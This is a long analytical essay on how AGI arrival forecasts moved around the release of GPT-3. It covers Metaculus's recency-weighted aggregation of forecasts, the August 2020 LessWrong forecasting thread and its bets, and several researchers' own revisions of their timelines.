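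Fading enthusiasm fits the timing better. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* describes people being impressed by GPT-3 samples for months, until about the end of 2020. The weak-AGI date was lowest in August and November, and began to rise soon afterwards. The general-AI question opened during the same excitement, so its date could have risen for the same reason. By October 2021 the weak-AGI date had recovered 15 of the 18 years it had lost, which is consistent with an overreaction followed by a correction.

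This explanation also has a problem, because losing enthusiasm for GPT-3 doesn't necessarily give someone a reason to move AGI to a later date. The same retrospective describes researchers deciding that GPT-3's abilities were obvious all along, because anyone could have predicted them by extending the trend. Someone who lost interest for that reason should expect the trend to continue. Fading enthusiasm would explain the rise only if forecasters had decided that GPT-3 was a smaller step towards passing the tests than they first thought. That is plausible, since users had had months to find its mistakes, but none of the people who discussed the rise quoted a forecaster who said so.

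The rise could also have happened without anyone changing their mind, if people with later dates joined during 2021 or those with earlier dates stopped updating their forecasts. The passage of time accounts for about one year of the rise, and the late arrival of GPT-4 can't have started it. Fading enthusiasm and turnover among forecasters would have to explain the remaining rise of more than a decade.

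### From 2022 to the latest readings

The fall in 2022 was about as large as the one in 2020. The weak-AGI date moved 15 years earlier, from 2042 in early April to October 2027 in December. Ten years of that change happened in April.

Between June and late October 2026, the Metaculus median for weak AGI moved from June 2028 to 3 September 2027. The median for general AI moved from February 2033 in June to 15 April 2030 in early December.

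In October 2026, the forecast date for weak AGI was only eight weeks earlier than it had been in December 2022. In between, it had moved to January 2026 at one point in 2023 and to June 2028 in the summer of 2026. The time remaining until the forecast date had fallen from nearly five years to less than one, almost entirely because four years had passed.

The lower quartile of that October reading was 23 September 2026, a month earlier, so users were giving a 25% chance to dates that had already passed. Some may have thought an existing system met the criteria, and others had probably left an old forecast in place.

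## How does Metaculus turn many forecasts into one date?

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts, giving the newest ones by far the most weight, and displays the median of the combined forecast. A few dozen people who forecast this month can therefore outweigh hundreds who haven't returned since last year, and the displayed date can move by a decade even if nobody changes their forecast.

### The weighting rule

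Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each user, so someone who has revised theirs ten times still counts once. It numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest, starting at 1, and gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to e^√*n*, where e is about 2.718. If *N* people have forecast, the share of the total weight that goes to number *n* is:

e^√*n* / (e^√1 + e^√2 + … + e^√*N*)

On a yes-or-no question, the community prediction is the weighted median of the users' probabilities. On a date question, each forecast is a probability distribution, so Metaculus takes a weighted average of the distributions. If a forecaster with 10% of the weight gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2040, that adds three percentage points to the crowd's chance of AGI by then. Metaculus then uses the median of the combined distribution as the single date.

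This rule almost certainly applied to date questions in 2020 and 2021. In *Platform update thread*, Anthony listed the changes to the site up to November 2020, and none affected the weighting. Forecasters in 2021 were quoting a description that has the same formula and mentions a "weighted community distribution function", which only makes sense for questions with a range of possible answers.

### How much weight the newest forecasts get

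With 20 forecasters, the weights rise from 2.7 for the oldest forecast to 87.5 for the newest. The newest five forecasts carry 54% of the total weight (351.7 of 653.8). The weak-AGI graph began with about 20 forecasters, so its starting point may have depended mostly on five people.

The same calculation for larger crowds gives:

| Forecasters | Newest group | Share of forecasters | Share of weight |
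|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 25% | 54% |
| 298 | 18 | 6% | 43% |
| 354 | 70 | 20% | 87% |

The last row could describe a question on which 284 people stopped updating their forecasts before 70 newcomers joined. The newcomers are a fifth of the forecasters but have seven-eighths of the weight.

Older forecasts stay in the calculation but soon have almost no effect on the result. In the crowd of 298, the older half of the forecasts together have 0.4% of the weight, and the newest forecast has more than 11 million times the weight of the oldest.

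Metaculus says that about √*N* people need to forecast or update to change the community prediction substantially. This follows from the formula, which gives the forecast *k* places before the newest about e^(−*k*/(2√*N*)) times the newest one's weight when *k* is small compared with *N*. The newest √*N* forecasts therefore have about 39% of the total weight (1 − e^(−1/2)), and somewhat more in small crowds.

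One of the site's AGI questions had 298 forecasters, which makes √*N* about 17, when it received almost 18 forecasts in a week and its median moved from 2043 to 2039. The number of people needed to move the median grows much more slowly than the crowd. By 2025, Metaculus listed 1,675 forecasters on the weak-AGI question, and the newest 41 would have had 40% of the weight.

### How the median can move when no one changes their forecast

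Suppose 15 people forecast AGI on a new question, and all of them expect it fairly late. Five newcomers then join who all expect it much earlier. Their forecasts give these chances of AGI by each date:

| | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 15 incumbents | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Each of the 5 newcomers | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Before the newcomers join, the community median is 2050. Afterwards they have 54% of the weight and the incumbents have 46%, so the crowd's chance of AGI by 2040 is:

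0.54 × 75% + 0.46 × 25% ≈ 52%

The median is now just before 2040. If each forecaster spreads their probability evenly between the dates in the table, it is early 2039. The median has moved 11 years earlier, although none of the 20 forecasters has changed their mind.

Some of this movement would happen under any fair way of combining forecasts, because the crowd contains more people who expect AGI early. With equal weights, the median would have moved to 2045, and recency weighting more than doubled that shift.

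Metaculus' help pages contain a smaller example of the same effect. Alex forecasts 80% throughout a five-day question, Bailey forecasts 60% but withdraws after the third day, and Cedar joins on the second day with 20%. The community prediction goes from 70% to 60% and then to 50%, although none of the three revises their forecast.

Newcomers move the date only if their views differ from those of existing forecasters. If the five had also expected AGI around 2050, they would still have had 54% of the weight, but the median would have stayed at 2050.

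### What happens when incumbents forecast again

The calculation above assumes that users who have already forecast don't forecast again. A user who does moves to the front of the ranking, even if their forecast is unchanged.

The date can also move later without anyone joining or changing their mind. Suppose five of the 15 incumbents return and submit their old forecasts unchanged. Their forecasts take the five most heavily weighted places and push the newcomers' down to numbers 11 to 15. The newcomers' share of the weight falls from 54% to 29%, and the median moves from 2039 back to late 2044. If all 15 incumbents did this, the median would return to 2049.

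Returning incumbents make just as much difference in a large crowd. If 70 of the 284 incumbents resubmit their forecasts after the 70 newcomers have joined, the newcomers' share of the weight drops from 87% to 11%. If they resubmit during the same weeks as the newcomers arrive, each group of 70 has about half the weight. To work out how much of a move the newcomers caused, we would therefore need to know how many incumbents came back and when, as well as how many newcomers joined.

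Metaculus now has a button for resubmitting an unchanged forecast. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* says that pressing it doesn't affect users' own scores but should make the community prediction more accurate. Anthony's list of changes up to November 2020 doesn't include the button, so forecasters who still agreed with their old numbers that year probably had to re-enter them by hand.

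Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that a forecast stands, and continues to be scored, until the user updates it. Someone who still expects AGI in 2050 therefore has little reason to forecast again, since leaving the old forecast in place doesn't hurt their score. But its weight in the community prediction shrinks as other people forecast. Someone who has just changed their mind does have a reason to return. After surprising news, the most heavily weighted forecasts are therefore likely to include too many from people who were impressed by it and too few from people who saw it and kept their old dates.

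### Why Metaculus favours recent forecasts

Metaculus wants the community prediction to respond to "big changes in forecaster opinion" without moving much because of a few outliers. Recency weighting does this well on short questions, where news can quickly make old forecasts useless. Suppose 200 people have forecast an election and one of the candidates drops out. With recency weighting, about 14 revisions would noticeably change the community prediction. With equal weights, about half the forecasters would have to update their forecasts before the median fully reflected the news, and many may have stopped checking the site.

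On about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions, weighting forecasts by recency gave more accurate community predictions than weighting them equally. Weighting by each forecaster's past accuracy worked better still. The choice of weights mattered more than whether the site used a median or some kind of average.

There is much less evidence about long questions. Charles Dillon, in *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality*, left out forecasts made more than a year ahead because he had previously found that Metaculus was poorly calibrated on questions that took that long. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.)

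The record on AI questions looks worse. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A year before the answers were known, the community prediction scored 0.145 across 334 questions of all kinds, but 0.254 on the 13 questions about AI. That is slightly worse than always saying 50%, although 13 questions are too few to conclude much. These scores reflect the forecasters' skill as well as the weighting.

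### Why AGI is a harder case

Metaculus needs a way to discount old forecasts on questions that may stay open for decades. Someone who forecast weak AGI in February 2020 and never returned hadn't seen GPT-3 or anything released after it. If all forecasts counted equally, hundreds of abandoned ones would keep the combined date from moving much, long after the forecasters had stopped believing them.

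But an old forecast on such a question isn't necessarily out of date, the way an election forecast is after a candidate drops out. If someone forecast AGI in November 2020 after months of thought, and little happened over the winter, their forecast was probably about as well informed in February as a newcomer's. The formula would still give the newcomer's forecast more weight.

The weights also depend only on the order of the forecasts, not on how much time has passed. They stay the same through a year without new forecasts. If 100 people forecast on the day after a famous demonstration, a forecast from the day before drops 100 places. Old forecasts therefore lose weight fastest when a question is popular, and its popularity may have more to do with press coverage than with how much forecasters have learned.

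Metaculus has since introduced automatic withdrawal, which removes a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user confirms it. This is useful on a question lasting a few months, because it removes old forecasts within weeks. But the weak-AGI question is due to close on 1 January 2200, almost 180 years after it opened, so 10% of its lifetime is about 18 years. By default, a forecast made in 2026 would stand until 2044.

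*Kairosis* (2024) proposes a method that might suit long-running questions better. For each past moment, it estimates the probability that the pattern of forecasts changed then, and it gives the most weight to forecasts made since the latest probable change. The method could keep using old forecasts through a quiet year but would discount them quickly after a real shift. It was designed for probabilities on geopolitical questions, so someone would have to adapt it for dates. It also couldn't distinguish between forecasters changing their minds and new forecasters arriving, since both change the pattern.

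### The pull of the displayed median

Forecasters can usually see the community prediction before they enter their own. Someone with no strong opinion about AGI might reasonably start from the displayed date and stay close to it, which makes the median look better supported than it is. In the August 2020 discussion of the weak-AGI criteria, one participant said they trusted Metaculus less after seeing people "piling in on the median" on some questions. Another replied that this was sensible for users who thought the crowd knew more than they did. The first participant agreed that following the median usually improves an individual's forecast, but said that too much of it drowns out people who know something different.

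Dillon used 626 resolved yes-or-no questions to test whether later forecasters were mostly copying the median. If they were, the range covered by the middle half of forecasts should have narrowed as more people joined. It barely changed, from about 22 percentage points with four forecasters to 21 with 32. The median also kept moving, by an average of seven points as the number of forecasters rose from 16 to 32.

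This suggests that copying doesn't become more common as a crowd grows, but some users may copy the median at every stage. Someone who replied to Dillon found that people favored the exact median, after allowing for their strong preference for multiples of five. The test also covered only forecasts made less than a year ahead. Copying could be more common on AGI questions, where few people have their own method and nobody expects to be proved wrong soon.

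Copying and recency weighting can together make a temporary move last. In the earlier example of a crowd of 20, five newcomers moved the median to 2039. If the next ten people all copy the crowd's forecast, their forecasts get the most weight and the median stays close to 2039. If those ten instead form their own views and agree with the original 15, the median moves most of the way back to 2050. In the first case, the graph shows a stable date even though only five people reached an early date on their own.

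Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question opens to limit how much the first few forecasts influence later ones. At the start of 2020, the prediction stayed hidden for 48 hours or until the question had ten forecasts, whichever came first. A single user could end the hidden period by forecasting ten times, so from 15 March the ten forecasts had to come from different users.

Metaculus had stopped hiding the crowd's date on the weak-AGI question by about 20 January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper came out. Anyone who came to the question because of GPT-3 could see that date before choosing their own.

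## What did the LessWrong thread of August 2020 show?

Fourteen people had posted forecasts in the August 2020 thread by 1 September. Their combined forecast had a median date of 20 June 2047 for human-level AGI, with about a 30% chance by 2036 and about a 20% chance that it would come after 2100 or never. Individual medians ranged from 2030 to after 2100.

### Where the idea came from

The thread grew out of comments on a link to Irpan's post. One commenter thought it was strange to give AGI a 10% chance in the next 15 years and then a 40% chance in the ten years after that. The chance per year jumped sixfold, from about 0.7% to 4%, and in Irpan's 2015 forecast it had jumped 24-fold. Someone who worked on Elicit said such jumps were much more obvious on a graph, and another commenter suspected that many people would revise their dates if they saw them plotted.

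Amanda Ngo, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ben Pace (2020) invited everyone to post a curve in *Forecasting Thread* showing when they expected "human-level AGI", a term the thread left undefined. They offered "extra credit" for explaining the curve, or for posting the curve of someone you disagreed with and guessing at the reason for the disagreement.

Ngo, who worked on Elicit at Ought, described the results in *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* (2020). The organisers combined the forecasts by averaging the curves, giving more weight to those with more votes from LessWrong users. For example, if there had been only two forecasts, with a 39% and a 5% chance of AGI before 2030, the combined chance would be 22% with equal votes, or 30.5% if the first had three times as many votes.

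A vote could mean that a reader agreed with the date, liked the explanation or enjoyed an unusual graph. Early posts also had more time to collect votes. The 2047 median therefore doesn't measure what a typical participant or the forum as a whole believed.

The most likely date in the combined forecast was 2 November 2033, more than 13 years before the median. The peak came early because several participants had put a lot of probability on the next 10 or 15 years, in case existing methods were enough to reach AGI, and spread the rest thinly over the century.

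The thread's median of 2047 is close to the median of 2050 in Cotra's draft report, but its 30% chance by 2036 is twice her 15%. Cotra was forecasting transformative AI rather than AGI, so the different definitions may explain some of the gap.

### Could existing methods scale to AGI?

The participants were dating different things:

| Forecaster | What they were dating | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | transformative AI | median late 2034 |
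| Ethan Perez | one model that can see, talk, act and reason | median 2046 |
| Sammy Martin | an agent that can plan and carry out its plans | 5% before 2030 |
| A participant with a late median | the first year of radical economic, technological or scientific progress | median January 2079 |
| datscilly | a system that passes tests from two Metaculus questions | median 2084 from the base rate alone |
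| Mati Roy | an AI better at any task than any human living in 2020 | median after 2100 |
| Tim Dettmers | a system that makes no "silly" mistakes | 2035–2037, or probably never |

Much of the argument was about whether developers could reach AGI by enlarging and combining systems that already existed, such as GPT-3. Participants called this "prosaic AGI". Perez split it into three stages, each with its own chance of success:

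| Stage | Chance of success | Years needed | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level language model | 3/4 | 1.5–4.5 | 2.5 |
| Adding vision | 2/3 | 2–6 | 4 |
| Adding the ability to act | 1/2 | 0–6 | 2 |

All three stages have to work, so the chance of prosaic AGI is 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 25%. Adding up the years for each stage gives a median of 8.5 years and a range of 3.5 to 16.5. Counting from August 2020, the median is 2029 and the range is 2024 to 2037. For the first stage, Perez thought developers could build a language model 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 before hitting serious hardware limits. More efficient designs might add another factor of 100.

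He gave the other 75% to a scenario in which AGI needs fundamental breakthroughs. Since breakthroughs are hard to predict, he spread 60 percentage points evenly over the years to 2100 and put the remaining 15 after 2100.

These numbers imply a median of about 2054, eight years later than the median of his curve. Prosaic AGI adds 25 percentage points by 2037, and the even spread adds another 25 in about 33 years from the start of 2021 (25/60 of 79 years). Perez later noticed that Elicit's smoothing had made the curve slope down towards 2100, when he had meant it to be flat. That would have moved probability into the earlier decades, so the smoothing may account for much of the eight-year difference.

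Kokotajlo agreed with most of Perez's reasoning but expected faster progress. He thought that if transformative AI needed no more than a 100,000-fold increase in computing, it would probably arrive within about five years. He gave it a 39% chance of arriving before 2030. If it hadn't arrived by 2040, he thought there was only about a 30% chance that it ever would, because by then computers might have stopped improving, research might have stagnated, or a war might have intervened.

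Pace wondered whether AGI would need enormous engineering projects, like the Large Hadron Collider, which are hard to organise and could delay AGI even if researchers were already on the right track. Kokotajlo replied that the speed of such projects would decide the date only if AGI needed between a 100,000-fold and a ten-million-fold increase in computing. Below that range, he argued, developers could build AGI with existing resources, and above it they would have to wait for new ideas. Even within that range, he thought ten years was long enough for a giant project.

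Martin doubted that larger language models would learn to plan. He started from AI researcher Stuart Russell's list of four abilities that machines still lacked: human-like language comprehension, cumulative learning, discovering new kinds of action, and managing their own mental activity. Researchers had taken about six decades to achieve two comparable abilities, object recognition and efficient search. Martin thought language comprehension might come by 2025. Even if progress had doubled in speed, he expected the rest to take about three more decades, so he put a lot of probability around 2050.

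One commenter argued that recent trends would lead to AGI within five years. If developers kept increasing model size at the same rate, GPT-5 would arrive in about three years, be 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 and match people at almost all text-based tasks. Martin thought such a model would be transformative but would still be unable to make long-term plans, which he considered necessary for AGI.

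### Base rates, slow adoption and physical limits

The user datscilly gave more weight to history than to GPT-3, and made the forecast that counts the search for AGI from 1956. One critic pointed out that the rule behind this forecast makes AGI more likely in the next year than in any later year. The rule gives about a 1.5% chance in the first year and 7% in the first five, but in 2020 there were good reasons to think AGI was less likely in the next few months than in, say, the 2030s. Another participant therefore moved some of the probability in datscilly's curve out of the first five years and smoothed the result, which looked much like the combined forecast at the time.

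A second critic suggested measuring the search in years of work by researchers instead of calendar years. This changes the forecast a lot because the field had grown so quickly. If half of all AI research had taken place in the previous ten years, and the field kept growing at the same rate, the total would double by 2030, and the rule would give a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 instead of 2084. Even if the field stopped growing, the date would be about 2035.

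The same critic doubted that "halfway" made sense as a starting point, because that reasoning would also put researchers halfway to building a rat's brain, a human brain and a vast superintelligence at the same time.

The participant with a median of 2079 expected a long delay between expensive, impressive demonstrations and systems that change the economy, because some essential tasks would be very hard to automate and would hold everything else back. They gave a 5% chance by September 2029, 25% by January 2049 and 39% after 2100. They were forecasting when AI would change the economy, so every delay in putting it to use made their date later. Someone forecasting the first capable model could have accepted the whole argument and still given a much earlier date.

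Dettmers, who worked on running large language models across many processors, thought AGI was physically impossible on ordinary computers. Engineers can't build structures smaller than atoms, chips can shed only so much heat, and signals can't travel faster than light. Adding more processors doesn't solve the problem, because they spend more and more of their time communicating. He still considered a roughly hundredfold improvement realistic.

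He saw quantum computers as the only way around these limits. He thought they could overtake ordinary computers in about 2035 if the overhead of correcting their errors didn't grow too quickly, so his curve peaked between 2035 and 2037. He expected AGI would never arrive if quantum computers failed.

The user Veedrac answered the point about the speed of light with a thought experiment. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to pass from one neuron to the next, and in that time light travels 1,500 kilometres, nearly the radius of the moon. A computer the size of the moon could therefore pass signals between its parts as quickly as a brain does. This is a good answer on the speed of light, but it doesn't address heat or cost, and Veedrac admitted that nobody could build such a machine in practice.

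### A bet on AGI before 2030

Another participant proposed a bet between Kokotajlo and Martin, based on the earliest date at which their curves clearly disagreed. Kokotajlo gave a 39% chance of AGI before 2030 and Martin gave 5%. The average is 22%, so Martin would pay Kokotajlo $78 if AGI arrived before 2030, and Kokotajlo would pay Martin $22 if it didn't. By their own probabilities, each would expect to make the same profit:

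Kokotajlo: 0.39 × $78 − 0.61 × $22 = $17

Martin: 0.95 × $22 − 0.05 × $78 = $17

Martin accepted, joking that if he lost he would be "far too excited/terrified/dead to worry". Kokotajlo saw this as the problem with the bet. He was pessimistic about anyone controlling AGI that arrived so soon, so if he won he might be dead, and if he survived he would have much less need for money. If the winnings were worth nothing to him, the bet gave him a 61% chance of losing $22 and a 39% chance of gaining nothing, an expected loss of about $13.

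Kokotajlo had already found a partial solution for another bet, at odds of 10 to 1. Jonas Vollmer had agreed to immediately lend him the amount he stood to win, so Kokotajlo could spend the money while it was still useful. In 2030 Kokotajlo would repay the loan with interest, unless he won the bet, in which case the other bettor would repay it. But he thought this amounted to borrowing at a high interest rate, and that an ordinary long-term loan would be better.

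Bets are therefore a poor test of whether people believe their early dates. Someone can sincerely expect AGI before 2030 and still refuse good odds. The proposed bet also had no criteria for settling it. Martin was forecasting an agent that could plan and Kokotajlo was forecasting transformative AI, so in 2030 they could easily have disagreed about who had won.

### Was the loose question a mistake?

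Ngo thought the vague question had worked "surprisingly well" because people used their preferred definitions, which showed how widely those definitions varied. A commenter on her post thought the vagueness made the numbers meaningless. "AGI" could mean a group of systems that replaced most menial jobs with a success rate above 50%, or a single system that did everything any person can do, without special training and at no extra cost.

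Dettmers' forecast supports the commenter. He said that if AGI were allowed to make "stupid mistakes" and only had to solve problems better than people on average, he would be "pretty much in line" with Perez. Changing the definition, but not his views about computers, would have moved his forecast from "the mid-2030s or never" to something like Perez's median of 2046.

The comments under Ngo's post include a more extreme example, a Metaculus question about transformative economic growth instead of AGI. Its median was 2093, 46 years later than the thread's median, with a quarter of the probability before 2058 and a quarter after 2165. The median then moved to 2189 over about a week.

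Users in the thread had a similar argument. One thought it would be more useful to ask when the world economy would grow by at least 30% a year. Another replied that a precise question might put people off forecasting, and would settle the definition before anyone had discussed it. That is a good reason to leave the question open in a discussion, but it does little to justify the combined median. An average of forecasts for transformative AI, an agent that can plan, and a machine that never makes silly mistakes isn't a forecast of any of them. Ngo said she was sharing the aggregate mostly out of curiosity.

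She found the participants' assumptions more informative. They typically dated AGI between 2023 and 2033 in scenarios where existing methods were enough, and between 2035 and 2060 in scenarios that needed a new approach. She suggested that future forecasters give a probability for each scenario and a separate set of dates for AGI if that scenario came true. Readers could then tell whether two people disagreed about scaling or about how long AGI would take.

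### What a single round of forecasts can show

Ngo counted two participants who revised their forecasts in the thread. Pace had given a 30% chance that the world would agree to hold off building AGI until it could be made safe. After the user Adele Lopez called this "wildly optimistic", Pace cut it to 15%, which now also included the chance that civilisation would collapse, and raised the chance that existing work would lead directly to AGI from 10% to 20%. After feedback from Adam Gleave, Perez raised the chance of AGI arriving after 2100 or never from 5% to 15%.

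Ngo said that several others changed their minds outside the thread. She thought the graphs helped because they made sharp peaks and unusually confident forecasts easy to notice.

Perez revised his forecast again in the comments on her post. Ngo had recalculated it, replacing the even spread in his breakthrough scenario with datscilly's base rate, and the median moved from 2046 to 2040. Perez thought the new curve represented his beliefs better but worried that it counted some scenarios twice, since a base rate for AGI already includes the chance that existing methods will be enough. His median moved because he had swapped one rough assumption about the distant future for another and removed the effects of Elicit's smoothing, not because a new AI system had appeared.

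These revisions all came after GPT-3, so the best available clue to its effect is the probability participants gave to existing methods being enough for AGI. Kokotajlo gave 30%, Perez 25% and Pace 20%. Another participant gave 5% to something like "GPT-6" being AGI.

If Perez had given prosaic AGI 5% in May 2020, instead of his later 25%, and had spread the other 20 points evenly over the years to 2100, his numbers would have implied a median of about 2065 instead of 2054. GPT-3 could easily have moved a forecast like his by a decade, but there is no record of what he would have said in May.

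GPT-3 could also have changed forecasts indirectly. When someone asked whether it had greatly influenced the thread, one participant said it had influenced their own forecast, but mainly by motivating them to think more carefully about when AGI would arrive. If this was common, some people's dates moved in 2020 because they replaced a vague impression with their first serious estimate. They might have reached the same estimate a year earlier if they had thought as hard then.

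The participants were also self-selected, and people who had thought a lot about AGI were probably more likely to take part. Their forecasts were not independent either. One participant posted a quick estimate influenced mostly by the other commenters, and found Dettmers' reasoning the most convincing. Another, however, complained that some forecasters had one big idea and ignored everyone else's.

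Perez wanted to see what each person forecast before and after reading the other forecasts. That would have shown how much the discussion changed people's minds.

The thread's combined median was 2047, while the Metaculus forecast for weak AGI that month was 2032. Most of the LessWrong users were forecasting something harder than the four weak-AGI tests, so the gap doesn't mean that they were more sceptical about AI.

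### Other forecasts on LessWrong in 2020

The question *10/50/90% chance of GPT-N Transformative AI?* (2020) produced some much earlier dates. Its premise was that GPT-6 or GPT-7 might be transformative, and that projects 100 times larger than GPT-3 were months away. One person gave a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2030 and 90% by 2040, taking "transformative" to mean that the world economy would grow three to ten times faster. The person who asked the question gave 2021, 2022 and 2025 for the same probabilities.

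A commenter objected that a 90% chance by 2025 left less than 10% for everything that could go wrong, including engineering problems, a chip shortage, a war, or scaling not working. The commenter thought these should get at least 50% in total. The asker replied that the dates applied only if the assumptions were true. Someone who gave those assumptions a 50% chance could agree with the asker's dates and still get only 45% by 2025 from this route.

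The asker had also expected GPT-4 by the end of 2020, but OpenAI still hadn't announced it in October 2021. The second assumption was therefore false, so the forecast can't be marked right or wrong. Quoting "50% by 2022" without the assumptions would make LessWrong look far more confident about AGI than the thread's participants were.

Ought also ran a contest on LessWrong about a forecast by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. According to *delegate a forecast* (2020), the forecast was about when most AGI researchers would agree with safety concerns, so it doesn't help estimate when AGI would arrive.

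In November 2020, LessWrong users could click on a scale to answer a set of questions about AGI, including whether it would need further breakthroughs as important as deep learning. One user checked whether their answers to four of the questions about the risk of catastrophe were consistent, since any three answers determined the fourth. The user's intuition for the last one was 41%, but the other three implied 47.6%.

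Someone entering numbers by intuition could easily miss an inconsistency of that size. It would move the median by almost nine years in the flat part of the forecast Perez described, where each year has about 0.76% of the probability.

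## How much did individual researchers say they had changed their minds?

Between 2015 and August 2020, Alex Irpan moved his median date for AGI five years earlier. Between 2019 and August 2020, Rohin Shah moved his median date for transformative AI more than five years later. In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, who led the funder Open Philanthropy, gave about the same chance of transformative AI by 2036 as he had in 2016. Several other people moved their dates at least ten years earlier, but they were comparing a forecast from the summer of 2020 with a later one, so the changes they reported don't include the first reaction to GPT-3.

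In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Ajeya Cotra recalled that Karnofsky's 2016 forecast was "at least" a 10% chance within 20 years. Karnofsky published new numbers in 2021, which a LessWrong user plotted in the August 2020 thread as a 10% chance by 2036, a median of 2060, and a third of the probability after 2100. Because the 2016 forecast was only a lower bound, his estimate may have changed in a way these numbers don't show.

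| Forecaster | What they were dating | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan | AI that can do 95% of economically valuable work | 2050 (2015) | 2045 (August 2020) | Irpan |
| Shah | transformative AI | about 2040 (2019), then after 2045 (August 2020) | about 2045 (undated) | August 2020 thread |
| Karnofsky | transformative AI | at least 10% by 2036 (2016) | 10% by 2036, median 2060 (2021) | Filan; August 2020 thread |
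| Cotra | transformative AI | about 2050 (2020) | about 2040 (2022) | Cotra |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | transformative AI | late 2034 (August 2020) | 2030 (about August 2021) | August 2020 thread |
| Matthew Barnett | radical economic, technological or scientific progress | January 2079 (August 2020) | about 2060 (undated) | August 2020 thread |
| Mati Roy | AI better than any human at any task | after 2100 or never (August 2020) | about 2051 (after March 2022) | August 2020 thread |

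The dates are medians unless the table gives a percentage. Roy's later median is an estimate from the probabilities he posted for each period.

### Irpan's five years

Irpan moved his median five years earlier, to 2045, which raised his probability of AGI by that year from the 10% he gave in 2015 to 50%. On Metaculus in 2021, a smaller change in probability, of 12 to 25 percentage points, was enough to move the weak-AGI median by 11 years.

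Part of the increase came from Irpan deciding that he had been overconfident. Machine learning had surprised him more often than he thought it should have, and not always by progressing faster than he expected, so he widened the gap between his 10% and 90% dates from 25 years to 35. He also thought his earlier dates were "absurdly skewed", with five years between 10% and 50% and 20 between 50% and 90%.

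If he had moved only his 10% date, from 2045 to 2035, and kept his median at 2050, the probability he gave to AGI by 2045 would have risen from 10% to 37%, assuming he spread the probability evenly between 2035 and 2050. A wider forecast with the same median could therefore account for 27 of the 40 percentage points he added.

Irpan's other reasons had built up over several years. A friend had once summarised an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which argued that there would be no clear warning before AGI. Irpan thought he already knew the argument, so he didn't read the essay until years later. He then found that the summary had left out Yudkowsky's point that researchers notice how hard everything is with their current tools and forget that the tools will improve. Irpan thought he had made this mistake himself. Small improvements multiply, so ten changes that each make results 1.26 times better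 together make them ten times better. He took a few years off his forecast for this.

He had also expected progress to slow because larger models would need more hand-labelled examples. By 2020, methods that learn from unlabelled data had improved much faster than he expected. Several image-recognition papers from the previous few months had impressed him, and GPT-3 had learned from web text without anyone checking every sentence. He raised his estimate of how much progress comes from computing power, as opposed to new ideas, from 50% to 65%. That made him expect AGI sooner, because the supply of ideas depends on the number of researchers, while consumers worldwide pay for better computers.

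GPT-3 did better than he had expected, and he was most interested in the demonstrations of it writing code. But he wrote, "I don't think GPT-3, by itself, is a reason to radically adjust". He pointed out that transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned on one task to learn another faster, had been disappointing. He also worried that learning from unlabelled data might work much better for language than for anything else.

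Irpan had already changed his dates before people began trying GPT-3, so the July demonstrations cannot have been the cause. The GPT-3 paper may still have influenced him, since he could have read its results before most people were able to try the model.

After ChatGPT's release, Irpan (2024) moved his 10% date for AGI from 2035 to 2028 and gave a 25% chance by 2035, but kept his 50% date at 2045 and his 90% date at 2070. In his 2020 post, he had imagined a route to early AGI in which a popular app brings in enough money to train ever larger models, and had called it unlikely. In 2024 he wrote that "everything I thought was unlikely came true". He reasoned that AGI would come fairly soon if scaling continued to work and would take a while if it stopped. This explains the earlier 10% date better than it explains the unchanged median, since stronger evidence for scaling should also make AGI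 by 2045 more likely.

### Cotra's report moved Shah to a later date

Shah later added a note to his forecast in the August 2020 thread, saying that he had "updated towards shorter timelines" and that his median was now roughly 2045. He also said that he "apparently" had a median of around 2040 in 2019, before he read Cotra's report. His median had therefore risen from around 2040 to some date after 2045, then fell to roughly 2045.

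Shah's forecast had moved about five years later since 2019, despite GPT-3, although comparing only his thread forecast with his later note would suggest that it had moved earlier. He probably wouldn't have mentioned this if he hadn't come across his old forecast, and other people's accounts of steadily earlier dates may leave out similar shifts to later ones.

Reading Cotra's report could easily lead someone to expect AGI later. As she explained to Filan, earlier writers such as Ray Kurzweil had expected AGI when a computer as powerful as the human brain became cheap, which gave dates between about 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they had underestimated how hard it would be to find the right program. Her own estimates of the computing needed to train a model somewhat larger than the brain ranged over about 22 orders of magnitude.

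Her method also gave GPT-3 little influence over the result, because it started from an estimate of the brain's computing power rather than from how impressive current AI systems were. A surprisingly good language model would not by itself have changed that estimate.

The same report moved another LessWrong user to an earlier date. This user replaced the numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet with ones they thought were more accurate and got a median of about 2030. A critic asked why the user didn't just admit that the intuition came first, if the method could produce 2030 as easily as 2050. The user replied that working with the model had changed their intuitions.

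### Why Cotra moved to 2040

Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra raised her estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She raised her estimate for 2050 less, from 50% to 60%.

The reason she considered most important was that she had lowered her standard for how capable the AI had to be. In 2020, she had pictured a system that could do almost anything a remote worker could do, especially scientific research. By 2022, she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because the rest would follow quickly. In her simplified example, people need ten more years to build an AI scientist, but only one if they suddenly get AI systems that make their research ten times faster.

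Cotra had thought that a transformative system would need to learn complicated new skills quickly, as people do, and that training it to do so would be very expensive. By 2022 she saw little evidence that this kind of training had become cheaper, but she decided that a system meeting the lower bar of speeding up AI research might not need the ability.

Another reason was that computers in 2020 offered nearly ten times as much computing per dollar as she had originally assumed. At her assumed rate of one doubling every two and a half years, that is about eight years of progress. Her median would have moved by less than eight years, because better algorithms and bigger budgets were also making training more affordable. She listed this reason last, and her list ran roughly from most to least important.

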